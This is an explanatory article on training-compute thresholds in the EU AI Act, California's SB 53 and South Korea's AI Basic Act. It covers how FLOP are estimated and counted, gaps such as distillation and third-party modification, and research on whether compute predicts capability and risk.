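# Training-compute thresholds in AI law, and what a tenfold higher cutoff means for domestic and foreign developers

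## What is cumulative training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to make an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in several places have used it to decide which developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) have extra safety duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the lower cutoff, at 10^25 floating-point operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, and several laws in the United States set a cutoff ten times higher, at 10^26.

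Lawmakers chose compute mainly because more of it tends to yield a more capable model. Their thresholds apply to cumulative compute, the total used across every stage of training that a given law counts. Laws differ in which stages they count, which can determine whether a developer near a threshold has any obligations.

### Training, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model trains on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The software then compares the prediction with the real token and, in the backward pass, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Training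 repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

The first and largest run of this kind is pre-training. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is more training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated for training by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

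Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

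Some accounts of both laws confuse total operations with operations per second. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* defines the EU measure as a cumulative number of operations "per second". In January 2026, ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* gave the Korean cutoff in "FLOPS", where the capital S normally stands for "per second", while Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* used the correct unit. An H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so reaching 10^26 FLOP per second would take about 100 billion of them. A developer with a few tens of thousands can perform a total of 10^26 FLOP over several months.

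### Estimating from the size of the model

The quickest estimate needs two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4, because the software must calculate how the error depends both on each parameter and on the signals from earlier layers.

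Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is no longer current, but it remains a useful marker because its total lies between the cutoffs, at nearly four times the lower and 38% of the higher.

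The estimate should count only active parameters, meaning those used to process each token. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every parameter is active for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. For example, a hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, and 20 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the lower cutoff. Using the total parameter count would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the higher cutoff.

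The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, accepts the formula for some large dense models in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which treats the extra work as small if the width of the model's internal vectors exceeds a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. A footnote in the guidelines replaces that width with the number of parameters, and a model with billions of parameters passes that test however long its texts are. A developer that trains heavily on very long documents would do better to count the operations directly.

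### Estimating from the chips, and the price of each cutoff

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Utilisation is also the weak point of the method. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest training set among the Commission's other examples. It is more likely that the chips ran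 far below 50% utilisation or that some of the hours went to other work. If so, the estimate is too high by a factor of three or more, and the error can't be detected from the chip-hours alone.

The same method can be used to estimate the cost of a training run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did this with early-2024 prices in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers at about 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, then multiplied the result by 1.5 to account for bugs, cluster failures and other waste. Developers have also done much of their training with 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is about half as high, the 989 trillion FLOP per second that the Commission uses. The lower two rows of the table repeat Clark's calculation at that speed and keep his other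 assumptions.

| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, no waste (Clark) | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| 8-bit numbers, 1.5× for waste (Clark) | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| 16-bit numbers, no waste | $14 million | $140 million |
| 16-bit numbers, 1.5× for waste | $21 million | $211 million |

So the lower cutoff corresponded to roughly $10 million to $20 million of chip time, and the higher one to $100 million to $200 million. These figures are proportional to the hourly price and inversely proportional to utilisation, and newer chips that do more work per dollar lower them. They cover only the training run, not salaries, data or the experiments that come before a large run. Running 16-bit calculations at 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would reach the lower cutoff in about 15 days and the higher one in just under five months.

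The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the cutoff for half the money, even though an 8-bit operation improves the model no more than a 16-bit one.

### What the European Union adds up

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs, fine-tuning and other post-training. The article says post-training uses far less compute than pre-training. That was fair for the models of its time, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so estimates that cover only pre-training now miss more compute than they used to.

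The EU's AI Act counts compute from a wider range of activities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Article 51(2) presumes that the model is among the most capable, and so has systemic risk (the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models), unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

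In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in particular any compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

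The provider counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data, including data it later discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. If a provider merges existing models or starts from another model's parameters, the total also includes the compute used to produce those earlier parameters.

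A good deal stays out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since they only measure the model;
- research whose benefit reaches the model only through what people learned from it, and experiments in synthetic data that failed;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- operations that the software repeats merely to save memory;
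- the training of a parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one.

The last of these probably matters most. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model, distil a smaller one from it, and leave the whole 10^26 out of the smaller model's total. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate private training text with the large model, but generating text takes little compute compared with training. It needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes.

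The guidelines' annex does not name reinforcement learning, but the training steps plainly count because they update parameters. The attempts the model generates during training are harder to classify. They are forward passes whose output the developer then trains on, so they closely resemble private synthetic data, and they also contribute to the model's capabilities. The sensible reading is that they all count, including those the developer discards. Using the per-token compute figures above, generating the attempts would add about a third to the compute for the updates if the developer trained once on every token, and far more if it discarded most attempts.

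To give early notice, a provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, since it has to plan and reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate exceeds the lower cutoff, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If it is under, the provider must keep tracking the total even after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life. A model that launched at 9 × 10^24 can therefore cross the cutoff through updates a year later.

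### California and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention synthetic data and has no list of exclusions. A developer could argue that generating data is not a training run, or that it is an integral part of one.

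The Korean decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more and adds further conditions. Lower-level texts from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, cover how to count the compute. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary of MSIT's September 2025 drafts, describes a guideline that specifies when to assess the cumulative total, which components to include and how to calculate it.

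The fullest public account of the rule comes from a critic, BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. BSA sent MSIT comments on a draft notice on 24 August 2026. As quoted in BSA (2026), the draft counts all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning. But it lets an AI business operator (the Act's term for a firm that develops AI or offers products and services that use it) exclude computation that did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, and it wants MSIT to delay the notice until a working group has finished reviewing the Act.

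The objection has merit, even though it comes from an interested party. The EU excludes listed activities, so an engineer can apply the exclusions by sorting a log of chip use by activity. The Korean exclusion depends on results. If a round of fine-tuning changed a benchmark score by half a point, someone has to decide whether it made a substantial contribution, and under the draft the developer seems to decide first.

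| Stage | EU (Commission guidelines) | California (SB 53) | South Korea (draft notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as parameter updates | Counts, by name | Counts, as training-related computation |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless publicly accessible | Unclear | Probably counts |
| Data preprocessing | Not listed; the general rule may cover it | Unclear | Counts, by name |
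| Work that did not improve the model | Listed exclusions | No exclusions in the definition | The firm may leave it out |

Korea also counts preprocessing, but this usually adds little to the total. Suppose a developer runs a filter model with 1 billion parameters over 100 trillion tokens of raw web text to pick out the good pages. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.2% of the higher cutoff.

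The other differences can matter. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The pre-training compute would be enough to train a dense model of 100 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens. The synthetic-data compute would be enough for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to generate roughly 1.2 trillion tokens.

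8 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is 20% below the lower cutoff if only the pre-training run is counted, as is usual, but 20% above it under the EU's rules, so its provider has to notify the Commission. The choice of stages doesn't affect this developer in California or South Korea, because even the widest count reaches only 12% of the higher cutoff.

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%, report it to two significant figures and document their assumptions. With a reported figure of 1.2 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes values on both sides of the 10^25 threshold. A provider with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 could also report 9 × 10^24 in good faith and avoid the presumption.

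### When one firm modifies another's model

Under EU rules, a firm that trains an existing model further can become a provider in its own right. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did and the original carries systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to carry systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23.

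For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because further training doesn't change the number of parameters, meeting the test means training on a third as many tokens as the original run, or some 5.2 trillion. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls it forward-looking. It prefers a ratio to a fixed number because the same added data requires more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally.

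An earlier EU draft, the working paper of spring 2025, set fixed thresholds of a third of 10^22 FLOP and, for systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have made it a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

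The one-third ratio leaves a gap just under the lower cutoff. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second firm adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the cutoff. But the second firm used less than a third of the original amount, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, and the first firm's own total is still 9 × 10^24. The presumption therefore would not apply to either firm, though the Commission could still designate the model, a power it has regardless of compute.

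The Korean draft takes the opposite approach. According to BSA, an AI business operator whose substantial change brings an AI into scope takes on all the safety-assurance duties in Article 32 of the Act, which are to assess and reduce risks, respond to incidents and report. If the example were scaled up tenfold, to 9 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25, the second firm would be responsible for the whole model if its change counted as substantial, a term the draft doesn't define. BSA objects that this firm would have to assess risks across a life cycle that mostly took place elsewhere, without access to the original training data or test results, while the original developer would have no duties. BSA would limit the modifier's duties to the risks its own change creates. That seems fairer, but on its own it would leave nobody responsible for the risks in the original model.

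### Outside estimates and who can check them

Meta published the parameter and token counts needed to estimate Llama 3.1's training compute. Many developers of leading models publish neither, so outsiders have to work from reported chip counts, the length of a run, or comparisons with other models. If a press report establishes that a company used 30,000 H100s for 90 days, the hardware formula gives about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, or 2.3 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and the higher cutoff lies between the two results. Real estimates are even less certain, because the chip count and dates are usually uncertain as well.

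The Korean government and outside researchers disagree about whether any model has reached the higher cutoff. When the Korean Act took effect in January 2026, the government held that no model in the world had reached 10^26, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. MSIT's vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, wrote much the same on social media, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*, and described AI at that level as superintelligence that did not yet exist. By then Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public evidence, had put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, several times above the cutoff. Neither claim rests on a total published by the developer. Still, the government's certainty is hard to defend, because 10^26 of training compute cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and the largest companies were spending far more than that on chips.

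Only the developer, and to some extent the cloud company that rents it the chips, has the logs needed to settle such a question. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists verifiability after training as an advantage of measuring compute, but this holds only for someone with access to the records. In the EU, providers send the European Commission their estimate and a description of how they made it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and, since 2 August 2026, fine the provider. It is less clear how the Commission would audit the estimate. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, raised that doubt in 2025, and the final guidelines specify what providers must document but don't describe an audit.

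In South Korea, the task falls to MSIT. ZDNet Korea reported that for at least the first year of the Act, the ministry is limiting investigations and fines to exceptional cases, such as deaths or grave violations of human rights. So until at least January 2027, a company that estimates its own total at just under 10^26 is unlikely to have to show the ministry how it calculated that figure.

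## Why do lawmakers use training compute, and does it pick out the risky models?

A regulator who wants certain models examined before release has to choose them before there are any test results, users or incidents to go on. Training compute can be estimated at that stage from the training plan.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford list six advantages of using training compute. It rises with a model's capabilities and so with its risks. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training. They can't easily reduce it without weakening the model. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. And compute rises with cost, so a high cutoff spares startups and universities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute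 for Law and AI, gives nearly the same list.

The link between compute and risk matters most, because without it the other advantages would equally justify regulating developers by the size of their electricity bills. The protection for small developers also weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a training run at either cutoff would cost a tenth as much after about seven years.

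### From compute to capability to risk

The evidence for the link starts with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's loss falls as developers add compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a widely used form:

L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β

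L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. F is the part of the loss that scale cannot remove, and a, b, α and β are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Suppose a developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase equally, so that N and D each grow about 3.2 times. The parameter term shrinks by about 32% and the data term by about 28%, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above F.

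Training compute helps predict a model's prediction error, or loss, but risk also depends on how loss affects ability and how ability affects risk. Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk because both links are loose. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks, but on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, and on others an ability seemed to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, under which a sum with one wrong digit scores zero. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

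How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on many things outside the model that training compute doesn't measure. These include how many people want to misuse it, whether the same capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker drew a harsher conclusion in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know whether a given threshold is right. She also points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure. Some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised personal data, grow with model size but already occur in models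 far below either cutoff.

### The first-filter argument

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but give the threshold a different purpose. They would use a compute cutoff as a first filter to identify which models the developer and the regulator must examine closely. The results of that examination would then determine which safety measures the developer needs. If a model turns out to be harmless, its developer can drop any precautions taken in the meantime. Replying directly to Hooker, Heim and Koessler say her essay neglects this filtering function.

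Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

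Training compute is a crude measure, so it should trigger only light and provisional duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies this reasoning to registration, arguing that if the threshold catches a harmless model, the company does some extra paperwork, and in return the government can see what is happening in frontier AI development. It acknowledges that a rule restricting how companies deploy models would require weighing the benefits and drawbacks more carefully. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53, similarly advises against using training compute alone.

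The laws in force require more than registration. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Korea's safety-assurance duties also include reducing risks. Heim and Koessler think the EU rules can still fit their scheme if the required measures vary with the results of evaluations. A provider may try to avoid the EU duties by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities the law presumes, but under Article 52(2) this argument is meant to succeed only "exceptionally".

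Calling the cutoff a filter doesn't answer most of the technical objections to compute thresholds, which are about dangerous models that the cutoff misses. Closer examination can correct the mistake when the cutoff catches a harmless model, but a model the cutoff misses doesn't get that examination. The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the cutoff, but the Commission has to learn of the danger some other way.

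### How well compute predicts test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how closely capability follows compute. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × N × D and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has this form:

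logit(score) = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term captures techniques that spread across the whole field, the developer term captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder captures what is specific to a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimate β₁ at 0.79. After a correction for guessing, a model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute.

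Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and about 45% among the major developers. But it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period, which ended in September 2023, and 88% in the last period. These results support using the threshold to find the most capable models at a given moment, but they give much less support to the idea that every model below the threshold is weak.

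Even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile, while the two legal cutoffs are only ten times apart. An efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26. However, many models in the sample used far less compute than either cutoff, and the spread near the cutoffs could be narrower.

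Scores rose less steeply with compute among large models than among models in general, which weakens the case for thresholds because the cutoffs apply to large models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, β₁ was only 0.47, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 61%.

The data have two weak points. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates for some models. They repeated the analysis without those models and found the same pattern. The study also left out reasoning models, because its data did not cover the compute such models use when answering.

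MMLU-Pro measures general capability, and a high score does not show that a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A similar regression using tests of hazardous ability would be more relevant to the law, but there doesn't seem to be one, so the link between capability and risk is still supported mostly by argument.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several estimates with their margins of error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a common capability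 scale and obtained individual estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

The table converts these figures to yearly rates and shows how long a tenfold saving would take at each rate. The rate for Mertens and colleagues comes from their finding that shared techniques saved a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Years to a tenfold saving |
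|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
| Image classifiers (same paper) | 2.5× (1.4–8) | 2.5 (1.1–6.9) |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware (same paper) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 2.0 (1.2–5.3) |
| Shared techniques, 2023 to 2024 (Mertens and colleagues) | about 3.5× | 1.8 |
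| Common capability scale (Ho and colleagues) | about 10× (2–400) | 1.0 (0.4–3.3) |

Three times a year is a fair middle value. At that rate, the time until a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP costs only 10^25 is:

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.303 / 1.099 ≈ 2.1 years

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in hardware: a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP, South Korea's cutoff, when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 would need 10^25, the EU's cutoff, by early 2028. The best model a company could then train just below the Korean cutoff would be as capable as one that needed 10^27 FLOP two years earlier.

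The steady rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past gain to two changes. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data. The gains also depended on scale. The usual estimate for a decade of progress is a factor of 22,000, but for a very small run of 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20. So a particular developer's saving may be far from the average, and the next tenfold saving could arrive in one step or take many years.

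Heim and Koessler reply that training efficiency improves gradually enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. They also distinguish this improvement from evasion, since a developer can't choose to use less compute and keep the same capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year. That is faster than most estimates of the efficiency gain, so the leading models tend to stay above a fixed threshold even as older capabilities become achievable with less compute than the threshold.

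Whether a compute threshold picks out the risky models depends on what makes a model risky. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison, applying it to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By that definition, a capability that models below the threshold can reach two years later no longer sets a model apart. But if the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the help is just as useful when the model costs a tenth as much to train, and more people can then afford to train one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* partly answers this worry by arguing that scrutiny of the first models to reach a capability gives others time to prepare defences before it spreads, though the benefit depends on someone using that time.

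### Small models, distillation and technological neutrality

Hooker gives examples of small models that easily outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, she also found a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters that scored lower than the best model below that size.

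These comparisons are of size, however, and the laws count compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did, which offsets part of the compute saved by making the models smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, that makes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama has about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters but took about a fifth of the compute. The example weakens the general claim that bigger models are better, but it doesn't show an error by either law, because both totals are below 10^25 and so neither cutoff would have ranked the pair wrongly.

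Distillation is a more serious problem, because a small model's training-compute total can leave out the compute spent on the large model it learned from. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, treats this as one sign of a wider failing in the EU rule, its lack of technological neutrality. Under that principle, a law should regulate what a product does and leave open how companies build it. A FLOP cutoff violates the principle because it rests on the assumption that scale will continue to determine which models matter most.

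Meyers and colleagues point out that companies are already turning to other methods: distillation, carefully selected data, reinforcement learning, and systems that combine several small models. A distilled model probably inherits some of its parent model's risks, so a cutoff that covers only the parent is too narrow. They also expect companies and officials to focus on counting compute when they should be studying the model, and some companies to game the count. They argue that the European Commission should rely less on the number and more on direct assessment as it gains experience. CERRE members including Amazon and Microsoft, both affected by the AI Act, supported the project, though the views are the three researchers' own.

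The gap for distilled models is smaller than it first appears. On Meyers and colleagues' reading of the Commission's guidelines, a model that a provider distils from its own model counts as part of the original's lifecycle, so it would stay within the rules whatever its own compute. The guidelines don't apply the same principle when another company does the distilling, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did if OpenAI is right that it trained on OpenAI's outputs. But a distilled model also needs a capable teacher model, and if the teacher was above the cutoff, its developer already had to assess it. That helps only if the assessment is also informative about the student, which may have lost the teacher's safety training.

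### Reasoning at run time

Since late 2024, leading developers have sold reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The reinforcement learning that teaches them to do this is part of training, but no training threshold counts the compute they use to write those steps for each question. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP on a single question. That is tiny compared with a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but without it the model may get the answer wrong.

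*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine training-compute thresholds, since a company could make a model below the cutoff as capable as one above it by letting it work longer. The paper also says that extra run-time compute stops helping after a while unless researchers find ways to use it, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Adding run-time compute to the legal total would create another problem, because the same model would be inside or outside the law depending on how someone used it.

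In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to leave the ranking of models mostly intact, and doubted that a model could overtake others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They cited estimates that such improvements could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, while fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They therefore advised regulators to count only pre-training compute and set the cutoff lower to leave a margin. A gain of 5 to 20 times is about as large as the gap between the EU and Korean cutoffs.

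A training-compute cutoff set between the totals for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have selected the weaker model and missed the stronger one. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model without a reasoning stage. GPT-5, released that August, could reason at length, and Epoch AI estimated that it had used less training compute in total. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted their common scale to results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on it, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. The gap of 0.56 is about as much as frontier models improved in a year. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released in September 2024, scored 2.16.

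One reversal is limited evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model. GPT-4.5 also performed poorly for its compute. Mertens and colleagues found it less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. The two models were also trained by different methods, at a time when one method was replacing the other. Once every leading developer trains reasoning models, those with more compute may well perform better again, particularly as some of these techniques work better on larger models. But the episode shows that ranking models by compute can fail within six months, even at the top of the ranking, where Mertens and colleagues had found compute most informative.

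### High performance and high risk

On the day South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, ZDNet Korea (2026) quoted an industry representative who said that a model above 10^26 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous to society and that the law needs a further criterion. Another said it was far too hasty to call a high-performance service risky because it makes good deepfakes, and warned that companies could lose the will to develop if the government did not set a clear standard. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) replied that the threshold is one way to anticipate future risks, not an absolute standard. ZDNet Korea noted that the ministry had not yet offered an alternative.

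The complaint is right as far as it goes, and Heim and Koessler would agree with it. High compute is a reason to check a model for risks, and the check may well find none. The deepfake example shows a different weakness in the threshold, because convincing fakes don't need a large model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which people identified fake images from a generator with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

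Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation campaigns, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. He based the campaigns on real cases and assumed they used AI models with under 30 billion parameters. He estimated that ten Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017, would have been enough for any of them. He admits that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can carry out every campaign, but he expects them to be able to soon, because the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

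Lowering the cutoff would not solve this. Puri found that ordinary work such as transcribing calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures needed more computing power than any of the attacks, so any compute limit low enough to stop the fraud would also block the spam filter. Heim and Koessler assign such harms to rules on particular uses of AI and to criminal and liability law, which apply regardless of how much compute a model took to train.

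## Why is the line at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the United States?

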